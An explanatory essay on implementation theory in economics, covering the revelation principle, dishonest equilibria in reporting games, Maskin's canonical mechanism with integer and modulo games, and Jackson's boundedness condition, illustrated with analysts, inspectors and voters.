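# Double implementation and integer games: making honest reporting the only equilibrium

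## Why is it not enough that honesty is an equilibrium?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. A government selling radio licences does not know what each bidder would pay, and a board does not know what its analysts have found. Both must rely on reports from people with their own interests. Leonid Hurwicz gave the field its first formal definitions in 1960 and brought incentives into it in 1972. Implementation theory, which grew out of a 1977 working paper by Eric Maskin, is the part of the field that studies all the equilibria of a set of rules, including the bad ones. Its tools include the integer game, in which agents name whole numbers and the highest wins, and double implementation, in which one set of rules must work under two theories of how people behave.

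### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from an example in Yan (2025), *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*. A board must decide whether to invest in a product, carry on as before or leave the market. A senior and a junior analyst have each studied demand and privately seen a high or low signal.

The *state* is whatever the agents know and the principal (here the board) does not. Here it is the pair of signals, so there are four states. The *social choice rule* specifies the outcome or outcomes the principal wants in each state. This board wants to invest if both analysts saw high, carry on if only the senior analyst saw high, and exit if the senior analyst saw low. Because this rule picks exactly one action in each state, it is a social choice *function*. A *mechanism* gives each agent a set of messages and assigns an outcome, which may include payments, to every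 combination of messages. In this example, each analyst can report "high" or "low", and the board acts and pays based on the two reports.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only his own. Everyone driving on the left is one, and so is everyone driving on the right, because nobody gains by switching sides alone. A strategy is *weakly dominated* if some other strategy does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. In a majority vote between two options, voting for the option you like less is weakly dominated, because it either changes nothing or helps that option win. Yet three voters who all prefer A can all vote for B in a Nash equilibrium, because no single vote changes the result. An *undominated Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. In this example,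 the only one is for all three to vote for A.

### Two analysts paid to agree

Suppose the board pays each analyst one unit if the two reports match, and nothing otherwise. In Yan's numbers, both signals are high with probability 1/3, both are low with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. An analyst who has seen high therefore thinks his colleague has also seen high with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3. If the colleague is honest, reporting "high" earns 2/3 on average and reporting "low" earns 1/3. Likewise, an analyst who has seen low earns 2/3 on average by reporting "low" and 1/3 by reporting "high", so honesty is an equilibrium.

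It has company. If the colleague says "high" regardless of what he saw, the best reply is to say "high" regardless as well, which earns the full unit every time. Yan counts exactly four equilibria in which the analysts do not randomise, and the board's fortunes differ a good deal between them:

| What both analysts do | Average pay of each | How often the board takes the action it wants |
|---|---|---|
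| Report honestly | 2/3 | Always |
| Always say "high" | 1 | 1/3 of the time |
| Always say "low" | 1 | 1/2 of the time |
| Always report the opposite | 2/3 | Never |

The analysts earn more by ignoring their signals than by reporting them. The last row, where both analysts invert their signals, is even worse for the board. Each pair of reports occurs as often as it would under honesty, so the board can't detect the inversion from the reports, however long it studies them. All four equilibria survive even if we assume that the analysts avoid weakly dominated strategies, because each report is the only best reply to something the colleague might do, and so neither report is weakly dominated.

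### The revelation principle

The board in this story has followed the standard method of mechanism design, which rests on the revelation principle. This is the result that a principal can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism with a *direct mechanism*, in which each agent reports what he knows and honesty is an equilibrium.

*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize for Hurwicz, Maskin and Roger Myerson, gives a short proof. It starts with any mechanism and one of its equilibria. An agent's type is his private knowledge, and m(t) is the message that an agent of type t sends in that equilibrium. In a new mechanism, each agent reports a type, and the principal applies the old rules as if the agent had sent the message belonging to that type. In the old mechanism, an agent of type t could not gain by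 sending m(t′), the message of another type t′. Claiming to be t′ in the new mechanism has the same effect, so he cannot gain by that either. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it produces the same outcomes as the original equilibrium.

This lets the principal search among direct mechanisms alone and still find the best outcome that any mechanism has in any equilibrium. But the proof starts from a single equilibrium and compares honesty with lying only for an agent whose colleagues are honest, so it doesn't establish what an agent would want to do if the others were lying. Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, called this a "serious caveat", and Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, complained that people often mistake a necessary condition for a sufficient one.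 Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proved that the principle is fully general only for a principal who assumes that the agents will play her favourite equilibrium.

If the other equilibria matter, we can no longer justify looking only at direct mechanisms. Palfrey and Srivastava give a small example with two agents dividing two goods. The first agent has two equally likely types, and the principal wants division x for the first type and division y for the second. The first type strictly prefers x, while the second is indifferent between them. Always claiming to be the first type is therefore an equilibrium, although the second agent would rather have y. The second agent has nothing to report in the direct mechanism, so he cannot prevent this. Palfrey and Srivastava give him one extra message, which swaps the two divisions. If the first agent always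 claims to be the first type, the second agent now sends the swap and gets y. The first agent then wants to change his report when he really is the first type, so the bad equilibrium no longer exists. Two equilibria remain, one with honest reports and no swap and the other with inverted reports and a swap, and both give the principal what she wants in each state. Some goals can only be achieved by adding messages in this way. *Implementation with Incomplete Information in Exchange Economies* (Srivastava and Palfrey, 1989) gives a rule that an indirect mechanism achieves in every equilibrium, while every equivalent direct mechanism has several equilibrium outcomes.

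### Partial, full and double implementation

A mechanism *partially implements* a social choice rule if some equilibrium gives the desired outcome. Paying the analysts to agree achieves this. A mechanism *fully implements* the rule if, in each state, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the desired ones.

What counts as an "equilibrium" in these definitions depends on the solution concept, the theory of behaviour one chooses. For a state θ, let F(θ) be the wanted outcomes, N(θ) the Nash equilibrium outcomes and U(θ) the undominated Nash equilibrium outcomes. Full implementation in Nash equilibrium means N(θ) = F(θ) in every state. *Double implementation*, as Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) define it in *Implementation Theory*, requires one mechanism to implement F under two solution concepts at once. The pair that matters most here is Nash and undominated Nash equilibrium, which requires N(θ)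 = U(θ) = F(θ) in every state.

Neither condition guarantees the other, even though U(θ) always lies inside N(θ) because every undominated Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. In the majority vote, U(θ) is exactly the majority's choice, but N(θ) also contains the outcome in which everyone votes for the option they dislike. Conversely, a mechanism may have only good Nash equilibria, all of which need somebody to play a weakly dominated strategy. U(θ) is then empty, and the principal has no prediction if her agents avoid such strategies. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that a planner cannot pick a solution concept to suit her purposes. With double implementation, she does not need to know which of the two describes her agents.

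### Why not simply expect honesty?

Participants in real markets sometimes settle on other equilibria, so we can't assume they will choose the honest one just because it seems obvious. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Robert Wilson's 1979 analysis of auctions in which all winners pay the same price. In some equilibria, each bidder bids aggressively for any quantity smaller than the share he expects to win. This deters the others from trying to take more, and the bidders divide the goods at a very low price. According to Paul Klemperer, an auction theorist whom the Academy also cites, implicit collusion of exactly this kind plagued the British electricity market.

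Brown, Park and Velez (2026) observed the same thing in a laboratory experiment in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*. Two workers, each privately a beginner or an expert, reported their skill, and the reports determined their tasks and salaries. A beginner's payoff depended only on his partner's report. He got 2 if his partner reported "beginner" and 4 if his partner reported "expert". Honesty was thus an equilibrium in dominant strategies, meaning that it was best for each worker whatever the other did. But always claiming to be an expert was also an equilibrium, and two beginners who both did so got 4 each instead of the 2 they would have got by being honest. A third participant, who stood in for the employer, lost money with every false report.

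In the version with neutral labels ("Option A", "Option B"), both workers chose the option that stood for "expert" in 60.8% of cases. Both were truthful in 28.3%, nearly always because both really were experts. Beginners told the truth about a fifth of the time, and 16 of the 24 workers claimed expertise in all ten paid rounds. The computer drew new groups at random each round, so this behavior didn't depend on having a regular partner. The conditions did favor collusion, since a beginner lost nothing by lying. Still, Maskin and Sjostrom had described multiple equilibria in dominant strategies as "typically much less worrisome" than other kinds, and in this experiment they were clearly a problem.

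The usual defence of partial implementation is that the principal can recommend an equilibrium. If she asks everyone to report honestly, anyone who expects the others to comply will comply too, because honesty is an equilibrium. This defence has some merit. When Brown and colleagues replaced the neutral labels with statements workers had to type out, such as "I am a beginner", the share of beginners' reports that were truthful rose from 20% to 65%. Maskin and Sjostrom also suggest that how the principal explains a mechanism may be an important part of designing it.

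A recommendation works only through what the agents expect of each other. Suppose an analyst has seen low and thinks his colleague will follow the board's advice with probability p and otherwise report "high" whatever he has seen. Reporting "low" then earns the analyst 2p/3 on average. Reporting "high" earns p/3 + (1 − p), which is more when p is below 3/4. Honesty is therefore the worse choice if he thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that his colleague will ignore the advice, and each analyst knows that the other would also earn more if they both ignored it. The agents could adopt a recommendation of their own, and it would be as self-enforcing as the board's. Hammond cites Demski and Sappington's 1984 work on contracts, in which two agents who know about each other can move together to an untruthful equilibrium that makes both better off. The general theory of recommendations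 has the same gap as the revelation principle. Whitmeyer (2026) notes in *What it is to Obey* that a principal can reproduce an equilibrium as one in which agents obey her without thereby ruling out other equilibria.

Recommending honesty therefore seems reasonable when the agents have no common interest in another equilibrium, or when they dislike lying enough to give up money to avoid it. A principal who cannot count on either condition has to change the mechanism.

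### What the agents know about each other

How much changing the mechanism can help depends on who knows what. The analysts have *private information*, meaning that each knows his own part of the state and has only probabilities for the rest. The version of Nash equilibrium for this case is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does the best he can on average, given those probabilities. Here the principal must first make honesty an equilibrium, which economists call incentive compatibility, and then get rid of the other equilibria.

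Sometimes the second problem has no solution. Palfrey and Srivastava consider three voters, each of whom independently prefers B to A with probability q, where q² is above 1/2. The principal wants the majority's choice. Any mechanism with a good equilibrium, one that delivers this choice, also has a bad one in which all three voters behave as B-supporters would, so B always wins. To rule out the bad equilibrium, the mechanism would have to give some A-supporter a message that produces A while the other two behave like B-supporters. But in the good equilibrium the other two are B-supporters with probability q², so the same message would get him A more than half the time, whereas following the equilibrium gets him A with probability 1 − q², which is less than half. He would send the message there too, and the good equilibrium would no longer be an equilibrium, so a mechanism that has the good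 equilibrium cannot contain such a message.

Under *complete information*, every agent knows the whole state but the principal does not. Colleagues who have worked on the same project may be close to this. The first problem then nearly disappears. Maskin and Sjostrom explain that with three or more agents, the principal can ask each of them to report the entire state and disregard a single dissenter. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because nobody can change the outcome by lying alone. But if three engineers who all know that a bridge is faulty report that it is sound, that is also an equilibrium, because the principal would disregard any one of them who told the truth alone.

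## How does an integer game remove dishonest equilibria?

The three engineers could all call a faulty bridge sound because the principal ignored any lone dissenter. If the principal instead believed every lone dissenter, any engineer could get his way by lying while the other two were honest. Under Maskin's rule, the principal acts on a lone objection only if the objector would have gained nothing by making it had the others been telling the truth.

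### Three inspectors

Suppose three inspectors know whether a system is sound or faulty. The principal doesn't know, and wants to deploy it (d) if it is sound and hold it back (h) if it is faulty. She could also order a retest (r), give inspector 1 a contract (e) or give inspector 2 a contract (q). The inspectors rank these five outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

| | If the system is sound | If the system is faulty |
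|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | e, d, r, h, q | e, r, d, h, q |
| Inspector 2 | q, r, h, d, e | q, h, r, d, e |
| Inspector 3 | d, h, r, e, q | d, h, r, e, q |

The principal knows this table but not which column applies. She would learn nothing by asking the inspectors to choose between d and h, because inspectors 1 and 3 always prefer d and inspector 2 always prefers h. The state affects only how inspectors 1 and 2 rank the retest. Inspector 1 prefers deployment to a retest if the system is sound, and the reverse if it is faulty. Inspector 2 prefers holding back to a retest if the system is faulty, and the reverse if it is sound.

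### Maskin monotonicity

A social choice rule F satisfies *Maskin monotonicity* if it still selects an outcome after the state changes, as long as the outcome has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Formally, let Lᵢ(a, θ) be the set of outcomes that agent i likes no better than a in state θ. The condition is that if a is in F(θ), and Lᵢ(a, θ) lies inside Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i, then a is in F(θ′).

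A mechanism can fully implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule has this property. Suppose a mechanism fully implements the rule, and a is wanted in state θ. Then some combination of messages produces a and is a Nash equilibrium in θ. Everything agent i could get by changing only his own message must therefore lie in Lᵢ(a, θ), or he would change it. Now suppose the state changes to θ′ and a falls in nobody's ranking. Everything agent i could get alone also lies in Lᵢ(a, θ′), so he still has no reason to change his message. The same messages are therefore an equilibrium in θ′ and still produce a. Because the mechanism's equilibria produce only wanted outcomes, a must be wanted in θ′.

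This argument holds whatever the messages are, so redesigning them can't get around it. Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), gives an example with two energy consumers, Alice and Bob. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Bob's ranking is the same in both states. Alice ranks gas first and oil second in both states, but in state 2 nuclear power moves from last place to third, above coal. Oil doesn't fall in either person's ranking, so any equilibrium that produces oil in state 1 also produces it in state 2, where the authority doesn't want it.

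Many familiar rules, including plurality voting, fail the test. Suppose three voters rank A first, two rank B first, and two rank C first, B second and A third. A wins. If the last two voters now move B above C, A has not fallen in anyone's ranking, but B wins by four votes to three. Maskin and Sjostrom report that if voters may hold any strict ranking, and the rule always picks a single winner from three or more possible winners, then only a dictatorship can be implemented in Nash equilibrium. Rules that allow several winners can avoid this limit, as can rules for settings where only some rankings are possible.

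The inspectors' example is such a setting. When the state changes from sound to faulty, the principal stops wanting d, and d falls below r in inspector 1's ranking. When the state changes from faulty to sound, she stops wanting h, and h falls below r in inspector 2's ranking. The principal never wants a retest, but she needs r as an option because without it each inspector would have the same ranking in both states, and no mechanism could tell the states apart.

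### The canonical mechanism

Monotonicity is necessary but not sufficient, so Maskin added a condition called *no veto power*, which requires a social choice rule to select any outcome that all the agents, or all but one, rank first. The main result of his *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999) is that with three or more agents, any rule that satisfies both conditions can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium. The result dates from the 1977 working paper, but Sönmez notes in *Minimalist Market Design* (2023) that the proof there was incomplete and that other economists published complete proofs in the 1980s.

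The no veto power condition often holds trivially. As Maskin pointed out in the lecture, if the agents are dividing goods and each wants more for himself, no two of them share a favourite outcome, so with three or more agents the condition never applies. The same is true of the inspectors, whose favourites are e, q and d. The condition is also not necessary for implementation. Maskin and Sjostrom give the example of a rule that accepts every outcome all agents like at least as much as the status quo. This rule can be implemented even though it lets one agent veto a change that everyone else ranks first.

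Maskin proved the theorem by building a mechanism that works for any such rule, now known as the *canonical mechanism*. Each agent names a state, an outcome and a whole number. I will call a report "consistent" if it pairs a state with an outcome the principal wants in that state. The inspectors have two consistent reports available, "sound, d" and "faulty, h". The principal then applies one of three rules:

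1. **Consensus.** If all agents make the same consistent report, she carries out the outcome they named.
2. **A single dissenter.** If all agents but one make the same consistent report, she looks up how the dissenter would rank the outcomes in the state the others reported. If he would like his own proposal no better than theirs, she carries out his proposal. Otherwise she carries out theirs.
3. **The integer game.** In all other cases, the agent who named the highest number gets the outcome he named. Ties go to the agent who comes first in some fixed order.

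This is easier with three agents, because the principal can identify the dissenter. With only two, she can't tell which one misreported when their reports conflict. She needs an outcome that would deter either agent, and some settings have no such outcome.

### Checking the inspectors' equilibria

Start with the cases in which the other two inspectors make the same consistent report. Rule 2 determines what the remaining inspector can get by himself:

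| The other two report | Inspector | What he can get | His best option if sound | His best option if faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sound, d" | 1 | d, r, h, q | d | **r** |
| "sound, d" | 2 | d, e | d | d |
| "sound, d" | 3 | d, h, r, e, q | d | d |
| "faulty, h" | 1 | h, q | h | h |
| "faulty, h" | 2 | h, r, d, e | **r** | h |
| "faulty, h" | 3 | h, r, e, q | h | h |

If the system is sound and everyone reports "sound, d", nobody can get an outcome he prefers to d by changing only his own report, so honesty is an equilibrium. The same is true of h when the system is faulty and everyone says so. In general, a lone dissenter from an honest consensus can't get an outcome he likes better.

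Suppose the system is faulty and all three inspectors report "sound, d". Inspector 1 can name r. The principal checks how inspector 1 would rank the outcomes if the system were sound, sees that he would like r less than d, and orders the retest. Inspector 1 actually prefers r to d, so he gains, and the joint lie isn't an equilibrium. If the system is sound and all three report "faulty, h", inspector 2 can gain by deviating in the same way. Monotonicity guarantees that somebody can do this whenever the agreed outcome is unwanted. If nobody could, the outcome would not have fallen in anyone's ranking between the reported state and the true one, so by monotonicity it would be wanted in the true state too.

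The integer game removes equilibria in which the reports disagree. If the principal simply ordered a retest under rule 3, the inspectors could all send inconsistent reports, such as "sound, r", and get a retest in both states. No inspector could change this alone, because rules 1 and 2 require at least two consistent reports. With the integer game, any inspector can get his favourite outcome under rule 3 by naming it with a number above the other two. Inspector 3 can do this with the inconsistent report "faulty, d", so that he doesn't accidentally agree with a colleague. When rule 2 applies, the dissenter can get only what that rule allows him, but either of the other two can abandon the agreement, create a three-way conflict and get his favourite by naming the highest number.

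An equilibrium under rule 2 or 3 would therefore require at least two inspectors to get their favourite outcome at once. No two share a favourite, so there is no such equilibrium, and the only equilibria in which the inspectors don't randomise are the honest ones. The general proof uses the no-veto-power condition to deal with equilibria under rules 2 and 3. If all agents but one share a favourite, they may all be content with it under either rule, and the condition ensures that the principal is content too.

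### Objections to the number race

The integer game has no highest number, but a real form or computer system would have one, and simply imposing a cap doesn't work. Suppose the highest permitted number is 1,000 and ties go to inspector 1. If all three inspectors submit inconsistent reports, ask for their favourite contracts and name 1,000, inspector 1 gets his favourite. The other two can't name a higher number, and neither can form an agreement with anyone by changing his own report, so this is an equilibrium whether the system is sound or faulty.

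Without a cap on the numbers, it is hard to say what a rational inspector should do in the race. If he knows the other numbers, any larger number is a best reply. But if he thinks a rival might name any number, however large, each increase improves his chances, so he has no best reply. Naming e with 8 is also weakly dominated by naming e with 9, which is weakly dominated by naming e with 10, and so on without end. Jackson's boundedness condition excludes such endless chains.

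A *modulo game* uses a finite set of numbers instead of an infinite one. With three inspectors, each names 1, 2 or 3, and the principal divides the total by three. Inspector 1 wins if the remainder is 1, inspector 2 if it is 2, and inspector 3 if it is 0. Whatever the other two name, each inspector has exactly one winning number, so an inspector who knows their numbers can still get his favourite outcome. The earlier argument therefore still holds as long as nobody randomises.

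The modulo game fails if the inspectors randomise. Suppose inspector 1 reports "faulty, e", inspector 2 "faulty, q" and inspector 3 "faulty, d", each with a number drawn at random from the three. All these reports are inconsistent, so no inspector can escape the modulo game by changing his own. Because the other two numbers are random, each inspector wins with probability 1/3 whatever number he names, so he can do no better than ask for his favourite outcome. This is a Nash equilibrium in both states. It produces e, q and d with probability 1/3 each, so a faulty system is never held back and goes into use a third of the time. I think this is a serious defect, because choosing a number at random is natural in a game like this.

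Randomising also causes a problem for the integer version, though one Maskin could repair. Suppose the system is faulty, and inspector 1 expects his colleagues sometimes to agree on "sound, d" and sometimes to contradict each other. He would like to name r in the first case and e in the second, but he can name only one outcome. If he names e and the others agree, the principal turns him down and he gets d instead of r, which he prefers. He may therefore decide not to race, so we can no longer assume that anyone who can win his favourite outcome will try to.

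Maskin and Sjostrom describe a version, based on Maskin's 1999 paper, in which each agent also submits a plan. The plan specifies what he wants for each report the others might agree on, limited to outcomes he would like no better than the outcome that report leads to if the report were true. Inspector 1 can now ask for r if the others agree on "sound, d" and for e if they conflict. He loses nothing by also naming a very large number, and Maskin and Sjostrom show that every equilibrium, including those in which agents randomise, then gives a wanted outcome. The argument requires that he can make his chance of winning as close to certain as he likes. A modulo game doesn't allow this, so this version again needs an infinite set of numbers.

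Even the claim that the race has no equilibrium depends on which kinds of randomising are allowed. An ordinary probability distribution over the whole numbers puts nearly all its weight below some finite number, so a rival can almost always win by choosing a higher one. In *All Games Have Equilibria*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) allow "finitely additive" distributions, which can give each individual number probability zero while giving the whole numbers together probability one. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in such strategies, so the inspectors' race has one too. If each inspector asks for his favourite with an inconsistent report, none can leave the race on his own, so these reports and the race equilibrium together form an equilibrium of the whole mechanism, in which h never occurs.

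Nobody could draw a number from a distribution like that, so I wouldn't treat this equilibrium by itself as a prediction. But Khan and colleagues also show that some of these equilibria are always limits of equilibria, or near-equilibria, in finite versions of the game. Any race people could run would be finite, and the version capped at 1,000 already has a bad equilibrium without any unusual mathematics.

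### Does it matter if nobody ever races?

The standard defence is that the race never happens in equilibrium, because everyone reports honestly, rule 1 applies and the principal ignores the numbers. Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, makes a broader case for relying on Nash equilibrium here. Competing carmakers may be unsure what game they are in, but a designer can tell the players the exact rules and can sometimes choose rules that have only one equilibrium.

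She may also be able to do without a race. In another version of Maskin's energy example, the authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, although Alice always prefers gas to oil and Bob always prefers oil to gas. Alice chooses "top" or "bottom" and Bob chooses "left" or "right". Top and left gives oil, top and right gives coal, bottom and left gives nuclear power, and bottom and right gives gas. In state 1, Bob does better with "left" whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply is "top". In state 2, Alice does better with "bottom" whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is "right". Each state therefore has exactly one equilibrium, which gives the outcome the authority wants, and the mechanism needs only four combinations of messages and no numbers. The canonical mechanism is a tool for proving what is possible in general. Maskin and Sjostrom write that such mechanisms aren't meant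 to be realistic, and Sönmez agrees that this one isn't meant for practical use.

I find this convincing as a defence of the theorem, but much weaker as a reason to expect the inspectors to be honest. The proof shows that a joint lie is unstable, but not that the inspectors will move from it to the truth. After inspector 1 breaks the lie by naming r, the retest isn't an equilibrium outcome either, because inspectors 2 and 3 can each start a race for something they like better. Once all three are asking for their favourites with inconsistent reports, none of them can restore honesty alone.

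Honesty is also fragile when the inspectors begin with it. Suppose the system is sound and inspector 1 expects his colleagues to report "sound, d". He gets d whether he reports honestly or asks for e, because his request fails under rule 2. The same is true if inspector 2 asks for q. Asking for your favourite is therefore a best reply to honest colleagues, so the inspectors could all do it, each expecting the others to be honest, and end up in a race. Maskin (2011) accepts the general point that rational players can miss even a unique equilibrium if they are wrong about each other.

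A little doubt breaks the tie against honest reporting. Suppose inspector 1 thinks there is a 1% chance that inspector 2 will ask for q, and is sure that inspector 3 will report honestly with a low number. Let e be worth 10 to inspector 1, d worth 6 and q worth 0. If inspector 2 does ask for q and inspector 1 reports honestly, inspector 2 is the lone dissenter and the outcome is d. If inspector 1 asks for e instead, he starts a race that is worth 10 to him if he wins and 0 if he loses. Racing is better for him if his chance of winning is above 60%, and he can make that chance as high as he likes by naming a larger number. In the other 99% of cases, asking for e leaves him no worse off, so even a one-in-a-million chance that inspector 2 will ask for q would give him the same reason to ask for e.

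The defence therefore works only if the inspectors are practically certain of each other's honesty, and the mechanism gives them little reason to be. A fine for requests that the principal turns down would help. With the numbers above and 1% doubt, asking for e would gain inspector 1 at most 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 on average, even if he were sure to win any race, so a fine of 0.05 would keep him honest. At 2% doubt the gain could reach 0.08, and the same fine would not be enough.

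## What is Jackson's boundedness condition, and what does it rule out?

Maskin's mechanism works only if the inspectors are almost certain of each other's honesty. A weaker assumption is that nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. An inspector can avoid such strategies by comparing his own messages, without knowing what his colleagues want or whether they are rational.

A mechanism *implements a rule in undominated strategies* if, in each state, the outcomes the agents can produce with undominated messages are exactly the ones the rule selects for that state. The messages need not form an equilibrium, so each agent may send any undominated message, even if it is not a best response to the others' messages. In the usual setting, each agent knows only his own type, which is his ranking of the outcomes, and a state is a list of everyone's types.

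Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, proved that the principal can implement any social choice rule this way if she may use any mechanism at all and preferences meet a basic condition. The proof relies on a trick, and he proposed the boundedness condition to exclude it.

### Giving a player what he doesn't want

The trick is easiest to see in Jackson's own example, which Sen (2021), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms*, sets out in full. There are two players and two alternatives, a and b. Player 1 may prefer either, and only he knows which. Player 2 always prefers a. The principal wants player 1 to get whichever alternative he likes less. Asking him which he prefers would fail, because he would always lie.

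In the following mechanism, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column. Both lists are infinite.

| | z | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | … | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | b | a | a | a | … | a | a | a | … |
| u₁ | b | a | a | a | … | b | b | b | … |
| u₂ | b | b | a | a | … | b | b | b | … |
| … | | | | | | | | | |
| **y** | a | b | b | b | … | b | b | b | … |
| v₁ | a | a | a | a | … | a | b | b | … |
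| v₂ | a | a | a | a | … | a | a | b | … |
| … | | | | | | | | | |

Suppose player 1 prefers a. Like y, row v₁ gives him a against z, but it also gives him a against every c and against d₁, so v₁ dominates y. Row v₂ adds d₂ and dominates v₁, v₃ dominates v₂, and so on forever, so every message in the lower half is dominated. In the upper half, x gives him a against everything except z, where the u rows don't give him a either, so x dominates all of them. Every other row gives b against at least one of the d columns, so nothing dominates x, and it is his only undominated message.

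If player 1 prefers b, the halves swap roles. Row u₁ dominates x, u₂ dominates u₁, and so on without end, while y dominates every v and nothing dominates y. For player 2, c₂ dominates c₁, c₃ dominates c₂, and so on without end, and c₁ dominates every d column. His only undominated column is z, because no other column gives him a against y.

The principal therefore gets the outcome she wanted in both cases. A player 1 who prefers a sends x, player 2 sends z, and the outcome is b. A player 1 who prefers b sends y, and the outcome is a.

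It is hard to believe anyone would play like this. A player 1 who prefers a and expects z would get a from any row in the lower half, so x and z don't even form a Nash equilibrium. Or suppose he thinks z has probability 1/2 and spreads the other half over all the d columns. Row x then gives him a with probability 1/2. Every v row gives him a higher probability of a, and this probability rises towards 1 as he moves down the rows. Yet under the theory he chooses x, because for each v row there is a better v row.

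Jackson's general proof uses the same device in the form of an integer game. He called this kind of construction "tail-chasing" and found it throughout the literature.

### An undominated message to switch to

A mechanism is *bounded* if, for every agent i and type θᵢ, every message mᵢ that is weakly dominated at θᵢ is weakly dominated at θᵢ by some message mᵢ′ that is itself undominated at θᵢ.

Jackson's table fails this condition. When player 1 prefers a, the only rows that dominate y are the v rows, and each of those is also dominated. Row x is undominated, but it doesn't dominate y, because against z, x gives b and y gives a.

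This requirement seems right, given why an agent would avoid a dominated message. He drops y because v₁ is better, which is also a reason to send v₁ instead. If v₁ is dominated too, he moves on to v₂. If this chain ends, its last message dominates all the earlier ones, and the agent has lost nothing by avoiding dominated messages. If the chain never ends, he gives up each message for a better one and is left with x, which is not better than any of them.

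Every finite mechanism is bounded. An agent who starts at a dominated message can move to one that dominates it, and if that one is also dominated, he can move again. Dominance is transitive, because if m″ dominates m′ and m′ dominates m, then m″ does at least as well as m everywhere and strictly better wherever m″ beats m′. The agent can never return to a message he has left, since that message would have to dominate itself. With finitely many messages he must eventually reach an undominated one, which dominates the message he started from.

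The mechanism in Jackson's table depends on the chain being endless. If the rows stop at v₃ and the columns at d₃, then v₃ gives a against every column. A player 1 who prefers a sends v₃ and gets a, the outcome the principal was trying to avoid.

An infinite mechanism can also be bounded. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a bidder may name any sum, but bidding what the object is worth to him dominates every other bid. Even a mechanism with an integer game can be bounded, provided that naming a higher number is sometimes worse for the agent, so that higher numbers don't dominate lower ones.

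Requiring mechanisms to be finite rules out some social choice functions that could otherwise be fully implemented. *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation* (Carroll, 2014) cites an example by Dutta and Sen with two agents, two types per agent and two outcomes. An infinite mechanism fully implements their social choice function in Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but no finite one does. Their mechanism again uses an endless chain to remove the unwanted equilibria.

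### Strategy-resistance

Under boundedness, only a small class of rules can be implemented. Jackson showed that such a rule F must satisfy a condition he called *strategy-resistance*. Suppose F allows outcome a when agent i has type θᵢ. If his type changes to θᵢ′ and everyone else's stays the same, F must allow some outcome b that type θᵢ′ likes at least as much as a. So an agent who poses as another type can't get anything better than the best outcome F allows under his true type.

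The proof starts with a combination of undominated messages that produces a, which exists because a is wanted in the first state. If agent i's type changes to θᵢ′, the message he was sending may still be undominated. In that case, the same messages can still occur, so a must be wanted in the new state too. If his message is now dominated, boundedness guarantees that some undominated message dominates it. If he sends that message and the others keep theirs, the outcome is some b that he likes at least as much as a. All the messages are undominated, so b must be wanted. Without boundedness, the better message might itself be dominated, and then b would not have to be wanted.

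For a social choice function, b can only be the single outcome the function picks. The condition then requires *strategy-proofness*, meaning that an agent does at least as well by reporting his true type as by reporting a false one, whatever the others report. So a principal who wants exactly one outcome in each state can implement no more functions in undominated strategies than in dominant ones. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if agents may hold any ranking and the function can pick three or more outcomes, only dictatorships are strategy-proof.

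In the three-inspector example, Maskin's mechanism implements the principal's rule, which is to deploy (d) if the system is sound and hold back (h) if it is faulty, in Nash equilibrium. But no bounded mechanism that chooses among the five outcomes can implement it in undominated strategies. The argument starts from the outcome w that results when inspector 1 sends a message that is undominated if the system is sound, inspector 2 sends one that is undominated if it is faulty, and inspector 3 sends any undominated message. Inspector 3's undominated messages are the same in both states because his ranking is the same.

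Now suppose the system is sound. Either inspector 2's message is still undominated, so w must be d, or he has an undominated message that dominates it and produces d. Either way he likes d at least as much as w, so under his ranking for a sound system, w must be d or e, the contract for inspector 1. Suppose instead that the system is faulty. By the same reasoning, inspector 1 likes h at least as much as w, so w must be h or q, the contract for inspector 2. No outcome meets both requirements. Much of what is ruled out here becomes implementable again if the agents avoid dominated strategies and also play an equilibrium.

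### Can the agents reach a compromise?

A rule that allows several outcomes can satisfy strategy-resistance more easily, since only one of them has to be good enough for the agent. The natural candidate is the *Pareto correspondence*, which allows every efficient outcome, meaning one that the principal couldn't replace without making somebody worse off.

Börgers (1991), in *Undominated strategies and coordination in normalform games*, asked whether anything short of a dictatorship guarantees efficiency when agents merely avoid weakly dominated strategies. One answer is a dictatorship by lot, which Sen describes. Each agent reports a ranking, the agents play a modulo game, and the principal carries out the winner's reported favourite. Naming a false favourite is dominated, because it hurts the agent if he wins and changes nothing otherwise. Agents may randomise in the modulo game, but this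 does no harm because the principal is content whoever wins.

But under this mechanism somebody always gets his first choice. Suppose two colleagues are choosing a day to meet. The first likes Monday best, then Tuesday, then Friday. The second likes Friday best, then Tuesday, then Monday. Tuesday is what Börgers calls a *compromise*, an efficient outcome that nobody ranks first. Compromises are difficult to allow because, to make false rankings dominated, the principal seems to need to give each agent a message that can get him his true favourite. If the first colleague has a message that brings Monday wherever another would bring Tuesday, he won't send the other one, so they won't meet on Tuesday.

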